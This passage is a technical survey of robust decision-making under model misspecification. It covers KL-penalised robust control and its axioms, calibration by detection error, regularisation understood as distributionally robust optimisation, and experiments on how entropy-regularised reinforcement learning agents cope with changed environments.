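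The two versions can disagree when the stakes change. An agent with θ = 50 prefers a coin flip for 10 to a sure 4. If every amount is ten times larger, the agent prefers the sure 40, because the coin flip for 100 is worth only 28.3 to it. The adversary changes the odds further when more is at stake. An agent with a limit of η = 0.005 faces a worst-case probability of winning of about 0.45 at any scale, so it takes both gambles. One must therefore know the units of the reward to interpret a value of θ.

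The penalty is easier to compute with over many steps. Under a limit on the total divergence, the planner has to track how much divergence the adversary has left, which adds a variable to the state. But a limit is easier to interpret, since it defines a fixed set of models.

### Which rules of choice lead to these formulas?

Decision theorists start from rules about choices and work out which formula an agent must use if it obeys them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) showed that an agent obeying certain rules ranks options by their worst expected utility over a set of probability distributions. One rule is that the agent likes hedges. Another is that mixing two options with the same sure amount doesn't change which one it prefers. A KL limit gives one such set of distributions.

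The penalised agent breaks the mixing rule. Mixing the choice between the coin-flip for 100 and the sure 40 with a 90% chance of nothing has the same effect as dividing all the amounts by ten, and this reverses the preference. In 2006, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini weakened the rule to allow such reversals and obtained "variational preferences":

min over q of E_q[V] + c(q)

Here c is any convex penalty. Setting c to zero inside a set and infinity outside gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent, while c(q) = θ·KL(q, p) gives the penalised agent, whose preferences economists call "multiplier preferences". Hansen and Sargent note that the axioms for variational preferences do not determine c.

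Strzalecki showed in 2011 that adding one more axiom, Savage's sure-thing principle, singles out KL. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them. Many people violate it in another of Ellsberg's thought experiments, which uses a single urn holding 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. They would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so by the principle, anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

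An agent that judges each bet by its worst case over every possible mixture of black and yellow makes the same choices as these people. Its worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 on red and 0 on black in the first pair, and 2/3 on "black or yellow" and 1/3 on "red or yellow" in the second. An agent with a KL penalty and equal nominal odds for the three colours is indifferent within both pairs. To make the same choices, it would have to trust the known share of red balls and penalise only changes to the unknown split. An agent with a KL penalty can therefore distrust its model without showing the behaviour that motivated much of this theory.

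An agent may also have several models in mind and suspect that all of them are wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, who separated ambiguity from misspecification, gave axioms for this case. In a simple version of their criterion, the adversary can pick any model on the list without penalty and is penalised only for moving away from the list. Suppose the list contains winning chances of 0.5 and 0.4. An agent that trusted the list would value the coin-flip for 10 at 4, the same as the sure amount. An agent that distrusts the list, with θ = 50, values it at 3.76 and refuses the gamble, which it would have taken with 0.5 as its only model.

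Hansen and Sargent also discuss a version with two penalty coefficients, one for changing the weights on the listed models and one for changing the models themselves. Equal coefficients simplify the calculation because the two penalties then combine into a single KL divergence. They find equal coefficients too restrictive for many problems, and cite *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) for continuous-time settings in which the coefficients need to differ.

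### How large should θ be?

A reasonable agent should worry about models that its data cannot rule out and ignore those that its data clearly contradict. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) used this idea to calibrate θ in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*. They compute the worst-case model for a given θ and estimate how often a statistician with the available data would confuse it with the nominal model.

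A statistician choosing between the nominal model and the worst-case model picks the one that makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the average of the chance of picking the worst-case model when the nominal model produced the data and the chance of the reverse mistake. A probability of 0.5 means that the data don't help to distinguish the two models, and a probability near zero means that the worst case is easy to reject.

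Suppose the agent has seen 100 earlier flips of the coin. At θ = 50, the worst-case chance of winning is 0.45, and the statistician errs about 31% of the time. At θ = 20, the chance is 0.38 and the error rate is about 11%. At θ = 5, the chance is 0.12, and the statistician errs less than once in 100,000 times. An agent that refuses the gamble at θ = 5 is therefore guarding against a coin that the earlier flips rule out. At θ = 20, the gamble is worth 4.38, and the agent takes it. With 400 flips, θ has to rise to about 40 to keep the error rate near 11%, so an agent that holds the error rate fixed hedges less as it gets more data.

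*Doubts or Variability?* (Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, 2009), which the QuantEcon lecture follows, applied the method to a puzzle about share prices. US stocks returned 1.95 percentage points more per quarter than safe assets, or 0.254 standard deviations of the difference. A consumer with logarithmic utility who trusted a standard model of consumption growth would demand an extra return of only about 0.005 standard deviations. Tallarini had matched the data in 2000 by raising the coefficient of risk aversion from 1 to about 50. Lucas objected that nobody had found that much risk aversion in people's portfolios or insurance choices.

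Barillas and colleagues attribute the caution to doubt about the model. In the simplest version, the logarithm of consumption rises by 0.495% a quarter on average, plus a normal shock with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The adversary's best move is to lower the mean of the shock by

σ/((1 − γ)·θ)

standard deviations, where σ is 0.005 and the discount factor γ is 0.995. With T quarters of data and a shift of w standard deviations, the detection error probability is Φ(−w·√T/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

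For 235 quarters and an error probability of 10%, QuantEcon calculates a shift of 0.167 and a θ of 5.98. The shift lowers average growth from 0.495% to 0.411% a quarter. This change is hard to detect, but after 235 quarters it lowers expected log consumption by 0.196, which corresponds to a level about 18% lower.

The consumer behaves like one who trusts the model and has a risk-aversion coefficient of 34. The uncertain path must start 0.25% higher to be as attractive as a smooth path if the consumer trusts the model, and 8.9% higher if the consumer doubts it. Replacing the penalty with a limit on the adversary doubles the part due to doubt on a logarithmic scale, which raises the 8.9% to about 18%.

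If the consumer fears a worst case that the statistician would misidentify 10% of the time, the return that the consumer demands per standard deviation rises to about 0.17, two-thirds of the observed 0.254. Matching the observed figure requires a worst case that the statistician would misidentify only 3% of the time. Whether it is reasonable to fear such a model is a matter of judgement, but it is easier to discuss than a risk-aversion coefficient of 50.

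The error probability is also easier to carry from one model to another than θ. If consumption returns to a fixed trend after each shock, the adversary's changes do less lasting damage, and an error probability of 10% corresponds to θ = 1.20 instead of 5.98. An agent that kept θ at 5.98 would guard against much smaller errors in this model.

The method is less suited to an agent that enters a new environment, because it measures whether a model fits past data and so works best when the future comes from the same process. Ten thousand hours in an empty room give a robot no information about whether someone will put up a barrier tomorrow, yet under this method they would justify a large θ.

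### Is it wise to plan for the worst model?

Sims argued in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) that worst-case rules are at best convenient shortcuts to a proper assessment of probabilities. He thought most policy-makers would change their minds if someone showed them what these rules can imply.

Sims's main example is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of heads could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. It owns one ticket that pays 10 on heads and another that pays 10 on tails. Each ticket on its own is worth 4 in the worst case, so the agent sells each for 4.10. It has then exchanged a certain 10 for 8.20. An agent that valued all its holdings together would not make this mistake, but Sims is concerned with agents that apply the worst-case rule to each choice separately.

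This criticism is weaker against a KL penalty than against a fixed set of models. With a fixed set, the agent loses the same share of its money at any scale. A penalised agent with θ = 5 would sell two tickets that together pay 0.10 for just over 0.0995, a loss of at most half a percent. Sims also objects that worst-case rules violate the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent can violate it, but the penalised agent does not when p and θ stay fixed, because it ranks options by an ordinary expected utility.

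Defenders of robust control reply that a robust decision is often also Bayesian. Hansen and colleagues show that if the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter, the robust rule is also optimal for an agent that believes a particular worst-case model. Under further conditions the rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well under every model and better under some.

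The reply is weaker than it seems. If the agent in the coin-flip example can divide its stake between the gamble and the sure 4, then at θ = 5 it puts 20% into the gamble, and the worst-case chance of winning is 0.4. A Bayesian who believed in that chance would be indifferent between all shares, so the belief does not explain why 20% is best. As with the altered rewards earlier, this is because the adversary's best move makes the agent indifferent.

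The worst-case model is also an odd thing to believe, because it depends on what the agent wants. Hansen and Sargent give an example in which a statistician must say which of two models produced some data. A correct answer earns 1 if the first model is true and 0.5 if the second is. The baseline probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, but as the penalty for changing them goes to zero, the worst-case probabilities become 0.22 and 0.78. If a correct answer earned 1 in either case, the worst-case probabilities would both be 0.5.

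Both sides agree that one should examine these probabilities. Sims would discard a robust rule whose implied beliefs make no sense, and Hansen and Sargent consider the worst case worth serious inspection. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, made this check with four models in use at the European Central Bank. Full insurance against the worst of the four reduced expected performance only moderately, but the beliefs that would justify it put heavy weight on a single model.

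Sims would prefer to put explicit probabilities on the ways a model might be wrong. Hansen and Sargent answer that no prior can cover all of them. They cite a 1971 paper by Sims, among other works, for the result that any prior over an infinite-dimensional space of models puts all its probability on a set that is very small in a topological sense.

He also objects to the choice of which errors to study. The monetary-policy papers he reviewed hedged carefully against errors in the coefficients of a simplified model, but took for granted that the economy could not slide into uncontrolled deflation and that output above its normal level was as undesirable as output below it. He considers these assumptions more doubtful than the coefficients.

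Even the way one writes a model can hide an important error. In an example from Sims, a policy-maker chooses x so that a·x comes close to a target y, but does not know a exactly. If a has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the best choice is x = 0.8·y. Suppose the target averages 10 and is 11 today, so x should be 8.8. Economists often write such models as deviations from a normal level, which they calculate as if a were certain. The normal level of x is then 10, and uncertainty reduces only the response to the extra 1, from 1 to 0.8, so x is 10.8.

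A KL penalty on the adversary removes part of this problem, because it lets the adversary change the probabilities in any way, not just through a few coefficients. The penalty does not help if the policy-maker has the wrong objective, because the adversary can change how likely high output is but not whether high output is bad.

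## Does regularising a predictor protect it when the data change?

A penalty on a predictor's weights protects it against small changes in its inputs, and for many common models the penalty exactly equals the largest increase in loss those changes can cause. It offers much less protection in a new population, where the same inputs may go with different outcomes. On real changes of this kind, methods that minimise the worst-case loss have seldom beaten ordinary training.

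A predictor only outputs guesses, so it has no policy to penalise. Its nominal model is the distribution of the training data, which the adversary can alter either by moving the inputs or by changing how often each example occurs.

### Moving the inputs

A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·x for weights w and features x. If the adversary moves the features by δ, the prediction changes by w·δ. When the size of δ is at most ρ, the largest absolute error is therefore

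|y − w·x| + ρ·‖w‖*

Here y is the outcome, and the dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest value of w·δ over all moves δ of size 1. Suppose the weights are (3, 4), ρ = 0.1 and size means Euclidean length. The dual norm is then the length of w, which is 5, so the adversary can add 0.5 to the error by moving the features by either (0.06, 0.08) or (−0.06, −0.08).

The addition is the same for every example, so the worst average error is the ordinary average plus 0.5. Minimising the worst case is the same as fitting an ordinary regression with a penalty on the length of w. A different limit on the adversary gives a different penalty:

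| Limit on each move | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Added error at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most ρ | 5 | 0.5 |
| Each feature moves by at most ρ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
| Absolute moves sum to at most ρ | larger of 3 and 4 = 4 | 0.4 |

The penalty matters most when several sets of weights fit the data equally well. Suppose the two features are readings from two thermometers in the same room. Weights of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (10, −9) then give nearly the same predictions, but the adversary can add 0.07, 0.10 and 1.35 to their respective errors. The penalty favours the first set, which still works if one thermometer drifts a little. But if the outcome starts to depend on temperature in a different way, all three predictors are wrong by about the same amount.

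The equivalence depends on how one measures error. With squared error, the adversary in the (3, 4) example raises the loss from 0 to 0.25 when the original error is 0, and from 4 to 6.25 when it is 2. The increase depends on the original error, so no penalty on the weights alone can equal it. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, work out when the two problems coincide. One such case is absolute error with an adversary that moves each example separately.

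### The lasso and support vector machines

The lasso is a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. It tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so people use it to pick out the few features that matter. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that the lasso also solves a worst-case problem.

Their adversary disturbs the data feature by feature. It can add any error to the column of values for feature j, as long as the length of that error (the square root of the sum of squares over all examples) is at most c_j. The worst-case length of the vector of prediction errors is then

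‖errors‖ + Σ c_j·|w_j|

The proof has two steps. Each disturbance lengthens the error vector by at most c_j·|w_j|, so together they lengthen it by at most the sum of these amounts. The adversary can reach that sum by pointing every disturbance along the error vector, in whichever direction lengthens it. If the error vector has length 2, the weights are 3 and 4, and each c_j is 0.1, the worst-case length is 2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.7.

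The standard lasso squares the length of the error vector. The two versions have the same solutions, but at different penalty weights.

The worst case also explains why some weights are exactly zero. Suppose there is a single feature, scaled so that its column has length 1, and its correlation with the outcome is 0.2. An adversary with c = 0.25 can disturb the column enough to remove the correlation, so the best weight is zero, but an adversary with c = 0.1 cannot, so the feature keeps some weight. In general, a feature gets a nonzero weight only if it remains useful under every disturbance in the set.

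Changing the set of allowed disturbances gives other familiar methods. If one limit covers the disturbances to all features together, the penalty becomes the Euclidean length of the weights. A designer who knows how noisy each measurement is can therefore derive the penalty from the noise levels. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook that restates the equivalence, describes the worst-case solution as offering strong guarantees in noisy environments, but those guarantees hold only for noise within the chosen limits.

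Robustness to noise in the features doesn't imply other kinds of robustness. Xu and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that favours sparse solutions cannot be stable, where stability means that removing one training example barely changes the result.

*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), by the same researchers, studies classifiers. A support vector machine separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with a line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Its loss on an example x with label y is max(0, 1 − y·(w·x + b)), where w and b define the line. The loss is zero when y·(w·x + b) is at least 1, meaning the example is on the correct side by a sufficient margin, and grows linearly as that value falls below 1.

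Here the adversary can move the training inputs by a total distance of at most c. If no line separates the two classes, the worst total loss is the ordinary total loss plus c·‖w‖, where the norm is dual to the one that measures the moves. At least one example is then already on the wrong side, and moving it further adds ‖w‖ to the loss per unit of distance. The adversary reaches the worst case by using the whole distance c on that example.

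If a line separates the classes, the penalty may overstate the worst case. For example, a model with one feature, w = 1 and b = 0 might have two examples at +2 and −2 with matching labels. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 can move one example only as far as 1.5 or −1.5, where the loss is still zero, but the penalty is 0.5. Some popular methods map the inputs into a space where a separating boundary always exists, so their penalty is generally only an upper bound.

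The shared budget keeps the classifier from being too cautious. If the adversary could instead move each of 1,000 examples by c, the total movement could reach 1,000c. Xu and colleagues use this difference to explain why, when the noise is not malicious, an ordinary penalised classifier often beats one built for the larger set of disturbances. They also suggest choosing the penalty by splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measuring the direction and size of the disturbance.

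### Moving probability

In the results so far, the adversary moves whole examples. Wasserstein DRO lets it move any part of an example's probability. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total movement that turns one into the other, where each movement is measured as the amount of probability times the distance it travels. Moving all the data by 0.1 gives a total of 0.1, and so does moving 1% of it by 10.

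Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, take the worst case over all distributions within distance ρ of the training data. If the adversary can alter only the inputs, the worst expected loss is

average loss + ρ·(steepest slope of the loss)·‖w‖*

Absolute error has a slope of 1, so the weights (3, 4) again add 0.5 at ρ = 0.1.

Exact equality requires a convex loss whose slope is bounded, and inputs that can take any value. The slope of squared error is unbounded, and its worst case is infinite because moving less and less probability further and further makes the expected squared error grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so the penalty guards against images that cannot exist, and the true worst case may be smaller.

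The formula needs no condition about separating lines, but sometimes the adversary can reach the value it gives only by moving a tiny share of one point's probability a very long way, as in the example with points at +2 and −2. With 100 examples and ρ = 0.1, it could move a hundredth of one example's probability 1,000 units. Few designers have such a change in mind when they add a penalty. If, for every choice of weights, at least one example already lies on the steepest part of the loss, the adversary can do as much damage by moving whole examples.

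Ordinary penalties correspond to an adversary who can change the inputs but not the outcomes. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find this assumption hard to defend, since labels are often wrong. For regression, they let the adversary change the outcome too. If the combined change is measured by its Euclidean length, the penalty uses the length of (3, 4, −1), which is 5.10. For classification, they let the adversary flip a label, which counts as a change of fixed size.

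They tested the second idea on pairs of similar handwritten digits, such as 3 and 8, with 500 training images and about 12,000 test images in each of 100 trials. They chose all settings using only the training images. Allowing label flips raised accuracy over an ordinary penalty by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the digits and the classifier type. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the gain is evidence about learning from few examples, not about changed data.

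For neural networks, the penalty is only an upper bound. It multiplies a norm for each layer, because each layer can magnify a change in its input. Two layers that can each magnify a change tenfold give a factor of 100, even if no change to an actual input is magnified tenfold by both. Computing the true factor is NP-hard, even for two layers.

### Reweighting the examples

The adversary can also leave the examples where they are and change how much each one counts. Let the limit on the chi-squared divergence between the new weights and the original equal weights be η. By the covariance argument that bounded reward errors earlier, the worst expected loss is at most

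average loss + √(η·variance of the loss)

The adversary does this by raising the weight of examples with above-average loss and lowering the weight of those with below-average loss, in proportion to each loss's distance from the average. The formula is exact unless this would make a weight negative, which happens when η is large or a few examples have losses far below the rest.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10 of 100 examples. Its loss has mean 0.1 and variance 0.09. With η = 0.04, the adversary raises the total weight of the 10 errors from 0.10 to 0.16, so the worst-case error rate is 16%.

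Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use this result as a practical way to penalise variance. Penalising the standard deviation directly usually gives a problem that is hard to solve because it has many local solutions. The worst-case loss over a set of weights is convex whenever the loss itself is, and when the set is small, it is nearly the same as the penalised objective. In their classification experiments, minimising this worst case improved accuracy on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones. They also note that the method can be less efficient than ordinary fitting when the statistical model is correct.

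A reweighting adversary can only change the weights of examples that occurred, just as the KL-penalised adversary of robust control can only change the probabilities of outcomes that the nominal model allows. A Wasserstein adversary can also introduce a new example, as long as it is close to an old one or has little probability.

### Why the radius shrinks as data accumulate

Duchi and Namkoong tie the size of the set to the number of examples n by setting η = 2k/n in the notation above, where k depends on how confident the designer wants to be. The probability that the guarantee fails decreases exponentially in k. With k = 2, η is 0.04 for 100 examples and 0.0004 for 10,000. If a classifier errs on 10% of its training data in both cases, its worst-case error rate is 16% with 100 examples and 10.6% with 10,000.

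This is the right behaviour for sampling error, because a larger sample resembles its population more closely and the designer needs less protection against the difference. But more data from the old population does not make a new population any more similar to it. If the classifier errs on 25% of cases in another country, η must be 0.25 to cover that error rate, whatever the sample size. With 10,000 examples, this means k = 1,250 instead of 2.

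The usual radius for Wasserstein DRO shrinks too as the sample grows, but very slowly when there are many features, because it is set large enough to be confident that the set contains the true distribution. With 10 features, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that a smaller radius is enough, because the worst-case loss can exceed the true loss even when the true distribution lies outside the set. If one restricts the possible weights, halving this smaller radius takes only about four times as much data, whatever the number of features.

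Both calculations assume that the training examples and the future cases come from the same distribution. Economists make a similar assumption when they use detection error probabilities to calibrate robust control. A designer who expects a new population has to choose the radius using knowledge of that population, which the training data alone do not supply.

### A little robustness is cheap

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, argue that people judge DRO by the wrong measure. They give the adversary a penalty of 1/δ times a divergence, so δ = 0 means no robustness. For KL and small δ, the worst case is approximately

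average reward − (δ/2)·variance of the reward

This is the approximation from risk-sensitive control, with δ in place of 1/θ.

At δ = 0 the decision maximises the average reward, and a curve is flat at its peak, so a small change in the decision barely lowers the average. The same change reduces the variance noticeably, because the variance is generally not at its minimum there. Suppose a stake of x earns x·Y − x²/2, where Y has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The approximate objective is largest at x = 1/(1 + δ). Moving from δ = 0 to δ = 0.1 cuts the stake from 1 to 0.91, which lowers the average reward by 0.8% and the variance by 17%. At δ = 1 the average is 25% lower and the variance 75% lower than at δ = 0, so as δ grows, the same reduction in variance lowers the average reward by more.

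Gotoh and colleagues prove that this pattern also holds out of sample for small δ, when the reward is concave and the sample is large. They illustrate it with two problems, testing each solution on random resamples of the data. In a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, setting δ = 0.2 improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1% and reduced its variance by 33%. In a portfolio of 10 assets, based on only 50 months of returns, every positive δ lowered expected utility, but δ = 3 lowered it by just 0.07% and reduced the variance by 42%.

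The usual way to choose a penalty is to try several values and keep the one with the best average on held-out data. For the portfolio, this method would give δ = 0, which loses the reduction in variance. Setting the radius from a standard confidence level of 90% or more made the portfolio very conservative. Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting the average against the variance for a range of δ and choosing a point by eye.

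Lower variance helps when the model is wrong because the harm from a small reweighting is at most √(η·variance). A 42% cut in variance reduces that limit by about 24%. But these experiments resample the same months and patients, so they do not test the decisions on changed data.

### When planning for the worst case changes nothing

Reweighting can leave the choice of classifier unchanged. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that a classifier trained with distributionally robust optimisation can end up just fitting the training distribution.

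The reason is clearest when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The adversary then moves weight from right answers to wrong ones, and it makes no difference which wrong answers it picks. With η = 0.25, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time has a worst-case error rate of 25%, and one that is wrong 12% of the time has a worst-case rate of 28%. Lower ordinary error always means lower worst-case error, until the worst case reaches 100%. The same classifier therefore minimises both.

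This result is disappointing for a designer who worries about a particular group, such as patients from a small hospital. A classifier whose errors all fall on those patients gets the same worst-case score as one that spreads the same number of errors evenly across all patients. The adversary has too much freedom, because it can concentrate on any classifier's errors, wherever they occur.

One remedy is to let the adversary reweight only whole groups, such as hospitals. The classifier with all its errors in the small hospital then scores much worse. This method, called group DRO, minimises the highest average loss of any group.

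Group DRO has a different problem with large neural networks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that simply applying it fails, because these networks can fit every training example perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is almost nothing to reduce even in the worst one. The poor results for some groups appear only on new examples. A variance penalty has the same weakness, since losses that are all close to zero have almost no variance.

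Sagawa and colleagues combined group DRO with either a much stronger penalty on the squared weights than usual or early stopping. Both keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so the groups' training losses differ again. On one language task and two image tasks, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points, while average accuracy stayed high. The strong penalty was needed only for good accuracy in the worst group.

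This is probably the best evidence that a regulariser can help a predictor when the data change, but only for a limited kind of change. The designer has to name the groups in advance, and the training data have to include examples of each. The method then protects against a change in the groups' proportions. That protection doesn't extend to a new group, such as a hospital that contributed no patients to the training data.

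### Tests on real shifts

Domain generalisation is the harder task of predicting well in a setting that supplied no training data. Researchers had proposed many algorithms for it, but had tested them on different data, with different networks and different ways of choosing hyperparameters. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms under the same conditions on seven datasets, each with data from several settings. When carefully implemented, ordinary training, which minimises average loss, matched or beat the state of the art on all seven datasets.

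They also stress that every method has settings to choose, such as the weight of a penalty, and that the right choice depends on test data the designer does not have. They therefore tried three rules for making this choice, and they argue that an algorithm without such a rule is incomplete.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected examples of shifts that arise in practice, such as when medical images come from a new hospital. Networks did substantially worse on the new data than on data like their training set, and existing methods for handling such shifts did not close the gap.

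Whether any method could have helped depends on what changed. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its relation to the outcome. For example, a clinic might start to see older patients, while the risk of disease at each age stays the same. In the other kind of shift, the relation changes, so patients with identical records have a different risk than before. This often happens because the records leave out something important, such as diet. Images are less prone to it because people usually label an image by looking at it.

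Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured both kinds of shift in five tabular datasets. The datasets covered income, health insurance, moving house, taxi rides and traffic accidents, and most of the shifts were between places. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of training and test populations. In 87% of those pairs, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounted for more than half of the fall.

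A set of reweightings can include such a change, but only if the set is large. Suppose 90% of managers in the training data have high incomes, compared with 50% of managers in the new population. If managers are a tenth of the data and nothing else changes, the chi-squared divergence is 0.18. With 20,000 training examples, a set sized for sampling error with k = 2 has a limit of 0.0002. A set with a limit of 0.18 would contain the new population, but the predictor would also have to hedge against a vast number of others in which some different group had changed.

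Liu and colleagues then compared 22 methods, five of them forms of DRO, on seven pairs of populations. For each pair, they ran each method with 200 different settings and chose the best setting on data from the training population. The DRO methods did comparatively well on three pairs and poorly on the other four, and their results varied greatly with the settings. Groups of decision trees, a standard choice for this sort of data, were highly accurate on most of the new populations. But they lost about as much accuracy as other methods, and seem to have done well only because they started from a better fit.

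The comparison is a little unfair to DRO, because Liu and colleagues applied it to neural networks, which tend to do worse than trees on spreadsheet data. The DRO methods improved markedly when they chose the settings with data from the new population, which suggests that part of the difficulty is choosing the uncertainty set.

Liu and colleagues also tested methods that rebalance the training data and methods that limit differences in results between groups such as men and women. They built both on a standard tree method, and neither clearly improved on it.

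These benchmarks are evidence against the hope that a larger or cleverer uncertainty set will protect a predictor on a new population when the set is chosen without information about that population. They do not show that penalties on weights are useless, because they compare specialised methods with ordinary training, which often includes a modest weight penalty.

Better data helped more in one of Liu and colleagues' examples. They trained a classifier on Californians to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. The errors were concentrated among educated people in jobs such as management, law and teaching. The researchers guessed that language might matter there and added each person's English proficiency to the data. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, and the gap with California shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.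 The same feature made no significant difference when a classifier trained in California was used in South Dakota.

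## Do regularised agents do better in changed environments?

In most published tests, regularised agents cope better with a changed environment than unregularised ones, most clearly when the change blocks one of several ways to do a task. These results only weakly support the robustness theorems, because the theorems cover almost none of the tested changes. When a task needs precise control, an entropy bonus can prevent an agent from learning it even in the original environment.

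### New obstacles and moved targets

In the puck experiment, Eysenbach and Levine trained both agents with the same code for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus. One agent had an entropy weight of 0.01 and the other 0.00001, which is close to no bonus. The paper's main text names a different algorithm for the second agent, but the appendix gives these settings. Each agent made 100 attempts with three blocks, each 3 cm wide, about halfway between the puck and the goal. Since the agents differed only in the entropy weight, the bonus is the most likely reason that the agent with the larger weight often got past the blocks.

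Another test moved the puck in a random direction 20 steps into the episode. All the agents did well without this disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy weight coped with the larger shifts.

A third task required a robot arm to press a button, and the test shifted the button's apparent position. The entropy-regularised agent had learned to press the button from many poses and tolerated the shifts better. Its entropy weight was 10, a thousand times the weight in the puck task. A designer who wants this robustness therefore has to find a suitable weight for each task.

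In the peg task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole. This test came closest to a true worst case, because a search algorithm looked for the hole position that was worst for each trained agent. With small shifts in the hole's position, both agents succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the entropy-regularised agent still succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did. The unregularised agent always took the same route to the hole, whereas the regularised agent took many.

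Eysenbach and Levine also tested whether adding random noise to an ordinary agent's actions would work as well as entropy regularisation. In a two-dimensional navigation task with penalised red regions near the start, the entropy-regularised agent moved precisely past those regions and varied its path only later. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. The ordinary agent always hit the obstacle without added noise, and with enough noise to get around it, the agent also entered the red regions. The entropy bonus helped here because the agent learned where it could act randomly while losing little reward.

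### Action entropy against state entropy

Ashlag and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons. They trained the same algorithm without regularisation, with an entropy bonus on actions, and with a further bonus for spreading visits over states (state entropy). They repeated each training run 25 times and tested every agent for 200 episodes. For each bonus, they used the largest weight that reduced performance in the original environment by less than 5%, which makes the comparison fairer than one between arbitrary weights.

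In the first set of tests, the agent had to cross an empty 8-by-8 grid to a goal in the opposite corner. The researchers then changed the grid in three ways:

- They added a wall six squares long at a random position. The state-entropy agent clearly beat the other two.
- They blocked seven squares chosen at random. Both regularised agents beat the unregularised one, and the agent with only the action bonus was slightly ahead.
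- They moved the goal to a random square. The action bonus helped, and state entropy helped more, especially when the new goal was far from the old one.

The agent regularised with state entropy also did better in the puck task when blocks obstructed the usual route. The agent with only the action bonus varied its pushes around that one route and generally failed. This differs from Eysenbach and Levine's result, in which an action bonus was enough to get past similar blocks. The two experiments used different algorithms, entropy weights and block positions, so the benefit of an action bonus in this task seems to depend on such details.

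The state-entropy agents also had an action bonus, so either bonus could have produced the gain. Training with state entropy alone was unstable, so Ashlag and colleagues took an agent trained with both bonuses and continued training it for 2 million steps with only the state bonus. Its actions became much less random, but it coped with the obstacle almost as well as before.

The designers helped the state-entropy agent by measuring entropy only over the coordinates in which the obstacles later appeared (the puck's position on the table, or the agent's position and direction in the grid). A designer who did not know what kind of change to expect would have to guess which coordinates to use, and spreading visits over the wrong ones might not help.

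The gain also shrank when the agent estimated state entropy from few episodes. With four episodes per estimate, state entropy was no longer clearly better than the action bonus. Performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a designer would not notice the problem without testing the agent in altered environments. Raising the state-entropy weight improved performance with the obstacle at first, but this effect eventually levelled off.

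### Against methods built for robustness

Eysenbach and Levine also compared entropy regularisation with two methods designed for robust reinforcement learning, which train the agent against an adversary that disturbs its actions. They tested the agents by changing the masses of simulated walking and running robots. Over five training runs, with 30 test episodes each, SAC with a large entropy weight did at least as well as the robust methods.

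Part of this advantage might come from SAC itself, since the robust methods used an older learning algorithm called DDPG. Eysenbach and Levine gave the robust methods larger networks, a second value estimate (a standard feature of newer algorithms) and more exploration. None of these changes helped much overall, although larger networks made one robust method the best for a heavy one-legged hopping robot. Adding the adversary to SAC would have been a more direct comparison.

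Derman and colleagues compared three versions of one learning algorithm: an ordinary one, a robust one that solves for the worst model at every update, and one with their penalty on the policy and value function. They trained agents to cross a 10-by-10 grid with rocks, where every move went as intended. When they then made some moves go in random directions, the penalised and robust agents lost less reward than the ordinary agent. The robust version took more than two minutes to train, while the other two each took under four seconds.

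They repeated the comparison with neural networks on three classic control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. After training, the researchers changed physical quantities such as gravity or mass, either from the start or abruptly after 20 steps. Over five training runs, the penalised and robust agents did about equally well and usually beat the ordinary one. The exception was a change in the pole's mass, where all three performed similarly. An update for the pole task took 0.25 milliseconds for the ordinary agent, 0.83 for the penalised one and 7.7 for the robust one.

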